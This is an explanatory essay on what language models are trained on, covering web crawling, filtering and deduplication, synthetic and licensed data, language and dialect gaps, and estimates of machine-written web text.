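# Whether limits in training data bound what language models can learn

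## What is a language model trained on, and what would it mean for the data to limit it?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write software, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. They get most of their abilities from training data, most of which is text that people have put on the web. Many researchers and commentators think that because web text leaves out much of what people know and do, a model that learns from it must lack the same things. Some go further and conclude that such a model cannot be very dangerous. Judging either claim requires knowing what data developers train their models on and what it would mean for that data to limit them.

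A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The kettle has boiled, so I'll make the tea." Given everything before the last word, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 0.60 to "tea", 0.20 to "coffee" and 0.01 to "porridge". The training program looks up the token that came next and computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For "tea" the error is −ln 0.60, about 0.51. If the sentence had ended in "porridge", the error would have been −ln 0.01, about 4.61. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the right token would get a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this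 for each following token, trillions of times in all.

Researchers call this stage pretraining. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer to each prediction is already in the document, which is why developers turned to the web for text. A finished model writes by making the same kind of prediction repeatedly. A column in Communications of the ACM describes this process for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The model lists the most probable next words, a second program picks one according to the probabilities, and that word is added to the text before the next prediction.

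### From a web page to a corpus

A language model can learn from a web page only if a crawler has fetched it. For most developers, that crawler belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes regular snapshots of the open web. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), written by three people who work at the Common Crawl Foundation, puts a monthly snapshot at two to three billion addresses. The crawler sets a budget for each site and favours sites that are central in the web's network of links. In the statistical model that best fits their data, a stable core of well-linked sites appears in every crawl, but each crawl captures only part of a shifting outer shell. The core therefore makes up a larger share of each snapshot than of the web. If the crawler never fetches a page in the shell, no later step can recover it.

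The steps after the crawl are easiest to follow in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, because the institute published both the data and the recipe. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024. They extracted the readable text from each page, then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, very short or very long documents, and documents full of symbols or repetition. A language classifier kept only English documents. These filters left 38.8 billion documents.

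The next step was to remove duplicates, which arise because the same page appears in many snapshots and people copy pages from site to site. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. The last step cut long passages that recurred across the collection, such as standard headers and footers, and left 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) likewise reports that removing exact copies reduced the number of English documents in its corpus from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion.

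Some of the 9.7 billion surviving web documents were used more than others in training. Ettinger and colleagues sorted them into 24 topics and gave each a quality score from a classifier. The classifier's examples of good text included simple explanations from a Reddit forum and people's conversations with chatbots, so pages that resemble those score well. The team then trained many tiny models on different blends of topics, measured how each did on a set of tests, and chose the blend predicted to do best. That blend had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the raw web does. Within a topic, the team repeated the best-scoring pages and dropped the worst; in one example that they plot, the top 5% appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. How often the plumber's page appears in training therefore depends on its quality score and on how much text about home repair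 improves the test results.

Finally the team mixed the web text with other sources:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the final mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
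| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The mix contains more code and mathematics tokens than the pool does, because the team used those documents several times. The totals also depend on how one splits text into tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026) reuses the same mix with a different vocabulary and counts 6.35 trillion tokens.

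The final mix draws on 3.15 billion of the original 252.6 billion documents, about one in eighty. Less was lost than that ratio suggests, because so many of the discarded documents were copies. Much of the narrowing comes from developers' choices, which can change. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports small-scale experiments in which models of 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions. Developers also don't have to limit the text to English. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, with a web filter that kept both Chinese and English.

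Dolma 3 resembles the training data of the models most people use more in how it was assembled than in what it contains. Web text makes up a similar share of other open recipes, roughly 80% in the small training run that *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents. But Dolma 3 has no large collection of ordinary books and no privately licensed text, and commercial developers have used both. According to the blog post *Models were trained by reading the internet*, the training data for Chinchilla, an earlier Google model, included four million books. Companies seldom give such details. When Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model in July 2026, the company disclosed little more in its data documentation than that the material came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties, as Willison (2026) complained.

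### What developers add to the web text

"Trained on the internet" is a less accurate description of current language models than it was of GPT-3 in 2020. For Olmo 3, for example, Ettinger and colleagues followed pretraining with a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and question answering. More than half of those tokens were synthetic data, meaning text that a model or program produced. Some of the synthetic data was based on human writing, such as questions and answers made from Reddit posts and Wikipedia. Other sets contained step-by-step reasoning written by other language models. A further stage trained the model to handle long documents.

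Post-training then shapes how a model answers and acts. Olmo 3's "Think" version went through three rounds of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict worked examples of good answers, many of them synthetic. In preference tuning, it trained on pairs of answers, and the training made the better answer in each pair more probable. The last round was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The model writes the text it learns from in this round, and where a program can check the answer, nobody needs to have written a solution. Ettinger and colleagues found gains at every round.

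Commercial developers also buy data that was never public. In *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore*, Pike (2024) listed emails, internal manuals, phone recordings and contracts as data that developers could license, and cited reports that AI companies were paying one supplier, Scale, more than a billion dollars a year. Part of that money went to lawyers, accountants, poets and people with doctorates, who wrote new examples on request. Pike argued that developers can commission data that the web lacks. For instance, people rarely post "I don't know" online, so a company can pay experts to write thousands of examples that express doubt where it is warranted.

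Some language models are now trained on more than text. Inkling learned from 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to Willison. Information missing from web text may still appear elsewhere in such a model's training data, so one has to check there before concluding that the model lacks it.

### Four meanings of "limit"

People who say that data limits a model may mean any of four things.

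One way the data can limit a model is by leaving something out entirely. The plumber may never have written the page or may have put it behind a login, the crawler may have missed it, or a filter may have removed it. Whether the model can still work out the missing information from the rest of the data is an open question.

Data can also limit a model when a fact is present but rare. The plumber's trick might appear on only three pages out of billions, too few for the model to learn to recall it. Researchers call the many facts and situations like this the long tail. Barolo says that patterns which are rare in the data stay rare in what a model writes. Repeating the rare pages or producing synthetic variations on them can help, if somebody knows which pages matter.

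Training data can also limit a model by being too small in total, even when no particular item is missing. The model may need more text of almost any decent kind to reach a given level of skill. How much it needs depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how little data it can learn from. Whether the world's supply of text will run out is a separate dispute. Repeating text can make up for only some of a shortage. Ettinger and colleagues capped repetition at about seven uses because the benefit falls off quickly.

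The last meaning of "limit" is a ceiling on performance. On this view, a learner that only imitates cannot do better than the best examples it was shown. A program that perfectly predicted the moves of weak chess players would play weak chess, and training it on a million more weak games would not help. A ceiling depends on the quality of the examples, unlike absence and rarity, which depend on which facts, skills and people the data contains and how often. Because the argument is about imitation, it applies most directly to pretraining. It is less clear that it applies to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores instead of examples.

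These meanings are easy to confuse. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told TIME in January 2024 that language models need enormous amounts of data to become only moderately intelligent, and that they cannot plan anything beyond what they have been trained on. The first complaint is about the shortage of data and how inefficiently models learn from it, while the second is about what is absent from the data, so evidence for one would do little to establish the other.

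### The argument from missing data to lower risk

LeCun has kept to this position. In an interview described in 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026; "Yann LeCun: training AI on text alone can never reach human-level intelligence"), LeCun compared the data used to train a language model with what a small child sees. Twenty to thirty trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, come to about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has received roughly the same amount of data through the optic nerve, at about two megabytes a second. In LeCun's view, text contains only a narrow, abstract part of human knowledge, and a model trained only on text lacks a sound intuitive understanding of physics, causes and space. LeCun's company, AMI, is building "world models" instead, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers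 large language models a dead end.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the historian Ada Palmer, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI learns language from skewed sources* (2026), observe that most of the language people produce is spoken, so written text leaves it out.

LeCun also rejects the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. In the TIME interview the word was "preposterous", and Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports the same confidence nearly three years later. Holding both views is not the same as deriving one from the other. But the two often appear together, as they did in TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023), an essay on extinction risk which argued that models struggle with tasks that call for patterns they have not learned. Written out in steps, the argument that joins them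 runs like this:

1. Web data records only part of human life and knowledge.
2. A model cannot learn what its data lacks.
3. To bring about a catastrophe, an AI system would need some of what is lacking.
4. So people who warn of catastrophe from advanced AI overstate the risk.

Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, makes a related argument that depends less on missing text. Mukunda notes that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which have vast data, quick feedback and clear right answers. Curing cancer, however, requires waiting years for living bodies to respond, and armies and power grids take time to build however much thinking goes into them. Mukunda therefore advises caution about both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts. The obstacles in this argument are slow feedback and physical resources, which better web coverage would not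 remove.

Each numbered step needs its own kind of evidence. For step 1, researchers can count which languages, trades, places and kinds of speech reach the web, and which of those survive the crawl and the filters. For step 2, they can withhold a fact or a whole subject from a model and test whether it learns the missing material anyway, by inference, from images, or through reinforcement learning. The answer may well differ for absence, rarity, shortage and ceilings. Step 3 is more about the world than about models, and researchers have to go through the feared catastrophes one at a time, asking what know-how each would take and whether a human accomplice could supply it. Step 4 follows only if what is missing in step 1 is also what a catastrophe requires in step 3, and if it stays missing while developers go on buying, commissioning and generating data to fill the gaps they notice.

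## How much of human life and knowledge does web text record?

Step 1 of the argument, that web data records only part of human life and knowledge, is true, and good figures exist for some of the gaps. According to the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, now use the internet, and about 2 billion do not. The largest gap is between income groups, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. The gaps are smaller between urban and rural areas (82% and 63%) and between men and women (79% and 74%).

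Most people online write little that a crawler could collect. Pew Research Center's 2019 study of American adults on Twitter found that the most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of what people do post.

Still, a person who writes nothing online can appear in what other people write. Agronomists, journalists and census-takers describe farmers who have never used the internet. These second-hand descriptions may be wrong about how the farmers see things, but they can be accurate about how to grow millet.

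### Shares of the web by language

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language models by staff at the translation company RWS, shows the size of the bias. It lists speaker numbers for 30 languages beside each language's share of the pages in a Common Crawl snapshot from March 2026. The table gives ten of these languages. Its third column shows the number of speakers, including second-language speakers, as a share of a world population of 8.3 billion.

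| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Share of Common Crawl pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 18% | 41.06% |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 13% | 4.99% |
| Spanish | 560 | 6.7% | 4.66% |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5% | 0.65% |
| German | 135 | 1.6% | 5.98% |
| Japanese | 125 | 1.5% | 5.72% |
| Tamil | 85 | 1.0% | 0.049% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 1.0% | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.16% | 0.003% |
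| Czech | 10 | 0.12% | 1.15% |

English's share of pages in the crawl is a little over twice its share of speakers. Czech's is nearly ten times its share of speakers, and Czech has about 200 times as many pages per speaker as Tamil. So the languages of other rich countries are overrepresented too. Tagalog's share is tiny partly because people in the Philippines write much of their web text in English, so the crawl may represent them better than that share suggests.

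These percentages are rough. Common Crawl counts pages rather than tokens, and it sorts them by the main language an automatic detector identifies. Burkert and colleagues think the detector undercounts languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Bots or translation programs also produced some of the pages, so those pages don't reflect any speaker. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, reports that the Common Crawl Foundation is working on better language identification and on languages that web datasets overlook.

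A language's "share of the web" depends on whether websites or pages are counted, so a quoted share should specify the unit. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, almost unchanged over a year. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) cites W3Techs' figure of 1.3% for Chinese, about a quarter of the Chinese share of Common Crawl pages.

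Developers can increase English's share further, as the makers of Olmo 3 did by keeping only English text. Most companies don't publish the mix of languages in their training data, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated it by having each model generate 100,000 sequences of text and counting the languages. The estimate depends on the output resembling the training data. By this measure, the models tested lean strongly towards English.

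### Knowledge that never reached a public page

Nobody can count what people know but have never written down, so the evidence on oral knowledge is mostly individual cases. *Holes in the web*, an Aeon essay by Dennison, who studies AI system design at Cornell University, describes several from India. In Bengaluru, the Neeruganti community managed a chain of lakes for centuries, sharing out the water, clearing the channels and telling farmers which crops the rains would support. The city later turned to centralised supply and boreholes. People now restoring the lakes consult Neeruganti elders because the knowledge is not in writing. An architect told Dennison about missing the chance to learn how to make a kind of limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew the method had died.

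The essay also cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, in which more than 75% of 12,495 plant uses were unique to one local language. This is good evidence that losing a language can mean losing facts. It is weaker evidence about what AI developers can't get, because the study counted only recorded uses, and the real gap is the uses nobody recorded.

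Some of what web text leaves out may also be false. Dennison's father had a tumour on his tongue and took a traditional herbal oil instead of having surgery, and the tumour disappeared. Dennison finds it hard to believe that the oil was responsible. Adding many more accounts like this to a corpus would make it more representative of what people believe about medicine, but might not teach a model more medicine.

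Other missing text exists in digital form, but its owners keep it private. It includes medical records, articles behind paywalls, and the internal company documents that Pike listed as data developers could license. Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin, two of China's main platforms, don't share data with outside developers. Their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, build language models themselves and hold the data already. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and other fields. Gaps of this kind depend on price, permission and privacy law, so they can close in a way that the gap left by the brickmaker cannot. (Skill that people could not put into words even if asked is a different problem.)

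### How filters widen the gaps

Pages that reach the crawl must still pass through filters, which can remove some groups' writing more often than others'. Google researchers built the C4 corpus from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and used it to train the T5 model. One of C4's filters dropped every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without this filter and used a classifier to guess each document's dialect. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It also removed many documents that weren't pornographic. When the team sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups dealt with medicine,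 law and politics.

The 42% figure can mislead, though. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus, and putting back what the list removed raises that only to about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must therefore have arisen before the list was applied, whether in what people put on public pages, in what the crawler fetched, or in C4's other rules. One of those rules kept only pages that a detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. Some of the apparent shortage may be measurement error, since the dialect classifier was trained on tweets and may miss the same dialects in longer documents.

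Later work suggests that the problem persisted after C4. *Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that newer open corpora also often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters, including C4's old word list, over English sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women, 47.3% of those that mentioned men, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans.

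Because the set contains only flagged sentences, it can't be used to estimate what fraction of all text about these groups a filter would remove. The results also depend heavily on the filter. A classifier from an earlier version of the Dolma corpus flagged 8.1% of the same Central American sentences, and another classifier, HateBERT, flagged 0.4%. Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences for the study would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. But Stranisci and colleagues had chosen those sentences to include many on which the filters disagreed, which probably makes the filters look worse than they would on an ordinary sample.

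Word lists also remove much less text than the quality filters that developers now rely on. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), the C4 list removed between 1% and 4.2% of the mentions of named people, places and organisations in a sample, while filters that keep documents resembling a "good" reference set removed between 11.2% and 44.6%. A classifier that scores pages by their resemblance to a Reddit forum, as Olmo 3's partly does, will give lower scores to pages by people who write differently, whether or not the pages are accurate. But developers can change or drop a filter, and the discarded pages remain in Common Crawl's archive.

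### What site owners withhold

Site owners can keep pages out of future crawls, usually with robots.txt, a small file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler obeys the file. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked these files and the terms of service for the sites behind C4 and two other corpora. In the year to spring 2024, sites that had supplied about 5% of C4's tokens blocked AI crawlers completely. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was over 28%. Terms of service, which are harder for crawlers to read but can matter in court, restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

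Refusals have since spread unevenly. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of the reputable news sites it studied barred at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with only 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In China, publishers have begun adding bans on AI training, according to Stan. If developers respect these refusals and buy no licences, the newest part of their web text will become smaller and less reliable.

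If a site closes in 2026, its pages remain in the snapshots that Common Crawl took in 2018, and Dolma 3 drew on 104 snapshots. Old knowledge stays available unless developers choose to delete it. Developers lose recent news and new writing, but a large company can pay for much of that.

### Whose opinions models give

If some people write most of the text, a model trained on it might answer like them. To test this, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They compared the probability that a model gave each answer with how often each of 60 groups of Americans had chosen it. The models' answers differed from those of the public as a whole by about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change.

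The source of the skew was less obvious. Models that had only been pretrained came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while models also trained on human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, educated and well off. The second pattern can't come from web text alone, because the developers introduced it after pretraining.

Across countries, language models' answers are skewed towards the West. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave an OpenAI model questions from the World Values Survey. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) tested five OpenAI models up to GPT-4o in a similar way and found that all five resembled people in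 English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. But much of the mismatch remained when Santurkar and colleagues told older models to answer as members of particular American groups.

All of these models are now old, so the studies are better evidence of the skew's direction than of its present size. In late 2025, Dennison still described a growing body of research showing that models mostly reflect Western values and get more facts right about North America and Europe than about other places.

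Dennison adds that models exaggerate whatever is common. Suppose the training text names pizza as a favourite food 60% of the time, pasta 30% and biryani 10%. A model asked 100 times for its favourite may answer pizza far more than 60 times. Dennison attributes this to training models to predict the most probable token, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the error that pretraining minimises is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data. The exaggeration more likely comes from later steps, such as settings that favour the top-ranked word when the model writes, or post-training that rewards one style of answer. The model has still learned the less common answer, and may well name biryani if a user asks for a favourite dish in Hyderabad.

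### Unrepresentative, but often large enough

A corpus can be a bad sample of humanity and still contain plenty to learn from. A group's *share* of the text affects which opinions, dialect and assumptions a model defaults to when nobody specifies them, while the *amount* of text about a subject affects whether the model can learn it at all. For example, a student who read only Czech textbooks could become a good chemist but would learn little about the views of Tamils.

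The amounts are larger than the percentages make them sound. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, give the size of the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1 as about 15 trillion tokens. A language with 0.1% of a corpus that size has

0.001 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 15,000,000,000 tokens.

Fifteen billion tokens is about four times all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks text available for Dolma 3. At the usual English rate of about three-quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 250 years to finish it. Many languages need more tokens per word than English, so the actual reading time would be somewhat shorter.

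The same calculation is less reassuring for languages with few web pages. If each language's share of tokens matched its share of pages, and filtering removed nothing, Tamil would have about 7 billion tokens and Kinyarwanda 450 million. Fijian, with 0.0001% of pages, would have 15 million, roughly a hundred novels. A model could learn a good deal of Fijian from that, especially with help from related languages, but that much text won't cover Fijian law, medicine and farming.

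Burkert and colleagues measured how closely performance tracks these amounts. They had 53 models translate English sentences into each of 29 languages and then back into English. Three of the models also scored how much of the meaning survived, on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Their average scores agreed well with those of professional linguists. On the harder half of the sentences, German averaged 0.88 and French 0.87, while Quechua averaged 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. The correlation between a language's score and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl was 0.86. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.001% to 0.01% is the same size of increase as going from 1% to 10%, so a modest amount of new text could matter a lot for a small language.

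Web share does not fully determine a language's score, however. Maltese has half a million speakers and the same 0.003% of pages as Kinyarwanda, yet it scores about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which brings institutional support and carefully translated documents. A fairly small amount of such text seems to have made up for a lot of missing web text.

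The gap between languages is also shrinking. From the oldest to the newest models in the test, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten languages that Burkert and colleagues class as poorest in data, and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the nine they class as richest, excluding English. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the data-poor group. The gap narrowed partly because German and French have little room left to improve, and the starting point is uncertain because the test includes few models from before 2025. But a rise from 0.33 to 0.74 is too big to dismiss, and it happened while the data-poor languages remained a tiny part of the web.

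A model that scores low in a language may still know the subject being tested. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* gave models the same school mathematics problems in several languages, and they did substantially worse outside English, even though the problems required the same mathematics. The shares in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a model can learn about a subject that people have written up thoroughly in any major language, though they are a better guide for something people describe only in Quechua, such as a plant remedy.

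## Does bot traffic or machine-written text spoil the training data?

Bot visits to a web page don't change its text, but machine-written text could affect training data. If machines wrote most new text, developers would increasingly train models on the output of older models. The "dead internet theory", which has circulated on forums since the 2010s, holds that automated programs account for most activity online, and in 2026 several companies published figures that seemed to confirm it. The best-known figures count visits to web pages, so they don't measure how much text machines write.

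### Why bot visits don't end up in a corpus

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, reported in June 2026 that bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages. The French security company Thales puts the bot share of internet traffic at 53%. Osmonbekov (2026) gives both figures in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* and notes that the companies also disagree about when bots overtook people. Cloudflare dates the change to June 2026 and Thales to 2023.

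Cloudflare and Thales measured different things. Cloudflare's number covers requests for HTML, the code of web pages, during a single week that ended on 5 June (PPC Land, 2026). Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) covers all of 2025 and includes bots that bypass web pages and send requests straight to the software behind them (Chang, *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age*, 2026). Neither company can observe the whole web, and both have to guess which visitors are bots. Cloudflare's bot share also varies widely by day and place. When TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) appeared, the share was about 56%, down from 62% earlier that week, and in Gibraltar it was above 90%.

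The bot majority in web requests is also less dramatic than it sounds. Search engines and other automated programs have long fetched pages in huge numbers. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, IBM engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, so the bot share rises even when every search stems from a person's question. People still spend far more time online than bots do, according to Tom's Hardware, but an hour of scrolling or watching films produces few page requests.

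Bot traffic to a page doesn't change the text that enters a corpus. Suppose a plumber writes and posts a page about bleeding radiators. In one month bots request it 10,000 times and people request it 200 times, so bots make up 98% of its traffic, but every word on the page is still the plumber's. Common Crawl's crawler saves one copy per visit. If it comes back every month for a year, the developer's deduplication step cuts the twelve copies to one. The other requests are recorded only in the server's log, which is not a web page. Many of the bots are collecting text. Osmonbekov cites an estimate by the security firm HUMAN that crawlers gathering training data make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

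Bots can still affect training data in other ways, most directly by posting comments, reviews or whole websites that the crawler can then collect.

Bots and machine-written sites can also fake the signals that developers use to choose pages. For example, a developer who trains a quality classifier on popular Reddit posts is relying on votes that bots can cast. Links are another signal, since Common Crawl's crawler favours well-linked sites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 32 nearly identical machine-written sites that all linked into SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings. Such links might also bring a site more visits from Common Crawl. The effect is probably small, since measures of centrality give little weight to links from obscure sites.

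Heavy crawling also gives site owners a reason to block crawlers, and reputable news sites already do so much more often than misinformation sites. Some owners set traps with tools such as Nepenthes, which serves crawlers a maze of machine-made pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked what happened to these pages. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of one maze in 2025. The researchers searched part of FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, and found one maze page among more than 443 million documents. This is about the number expected, because FineWeb's filters keep 3% of maze pages and the crawl used for that part of FineWeb contained 34.

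Filters don't work as well on bad text that looks good. Another tool, Poison Fountain, puts out code. The researchers ran its output through a reproduction of the filters behind StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, and 93.6% passed, although about two-thirds of the code they audited had defects. These filters check a document's form but not whether its contents are correct. So far, though, the traps contribute a negligible amount of text compared with the people and companies who publish machine-written pages for commercial reasons.

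### How much of the web machines have written

Researchers estimate the share of machine-written text by sampling pages and running a detector, a program that scores how closely a text resembles a language model's writing. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Their detector flagged 10% of the pages in the latest snapshot as written or substantially edited by AI. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it flagged 35%. It also flagged about 1% of pages in snapshots taken before ChatGPT existed, when there was hardly any such text, so roughly 1% is the rate at which it mistakes human writing for a machine's.

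Other teams have reached higher figures. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Imperial College, the Internet Archive and Stanford, sampled websites saved by the Internet Archive and classed about 35% of those newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans Do*, the marketing firm Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles and found that about half of new articles had been mostly AI-written since early 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages in all languages and put the share at about 24% in August 2026. He and Govindan classified whole sites, using at least 15 pages from each, and judged 20.9% of recent sites to be mostly machine-written.

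| Study | What the share refers to | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
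| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |
| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly machine-written English prose | January to July 2026 | At least 20.9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the age of the pages. A crawl contains many pages that people wrote before ChatGPT, which lower the overall share of machine-written text. The Pew Research Center's two figures are consistent if a little over a quarter of the pages in the snapshot were new. This can't be checked exactly because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and Pew warns that the dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

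The machine-written share also depends on the kind of page. Graphite kept only articles and lists of at least 100 words that the publisher had labelled as articles. Companies that want search traffic produce a lot of these, so the share is higher than for club notices or product pages. Definitions also differ, since a person may use AI to outline, draft or edit a piece. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that this makes the line between human and AI writing fuzzier than it looks in Graphite's chart.

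The gap between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 24% is harder to explain, because both teams ran the same free detector, Open Pangram, on Common Crawl pages of any age. It is also wider than it looks. Pew studied English pages, and for pages only in English Visokay and colleagues' figure is 32.8%. Part of the explanation is that detectors miss things. In tests, Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully machine-written English text, and Visokay and colleagues corrected for the rest. The simplest correction of this kind is

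true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate).

With Pew's numbers, this gives (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.72 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13, or 13%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which are about 42% of what Common Crawl captures. If Pew's sample had the same proportion of short pages, and people wrote all of them, leaving them out would raise the estimate from 13% to about 22%, still well below 32.8%. The teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page and extracted its text differently, which may explain much of the remaining gap.

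Visokay and colleagues' estimate has the better design, but it depends on large corrections for its detector's errors. The detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022 and caught only 36% of machine-written text in languages other than English. Machines probably wrote or heavily edited between an eighth and a third of the English pages in a 2026 crawl, and at least a third of the new ones.

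These shares may already be too low, since text from newer models is harder to detect. He and Govindan used Binoculars, a free detector that worked well on the sites they built in 2025 with Wix's website-generating software. The same method caught none of the 67 sites they generated after Wix overhauled that software in September 2026. It also missed every site they made with several 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector identified all 67 Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

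Machine-written pages are concentrated in some parts of the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate their share at 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses. They put it at 11.6% on the few hundred sites at the centre of the web's link network, such as Wikimedia and Harvard, and 27.5% in the outermost tier of small businesses, local groups and personal sites. Some of these outer sites exist only to earn money from advertisements. He and Govindan found 18 such sites under one advertising account, with more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author.

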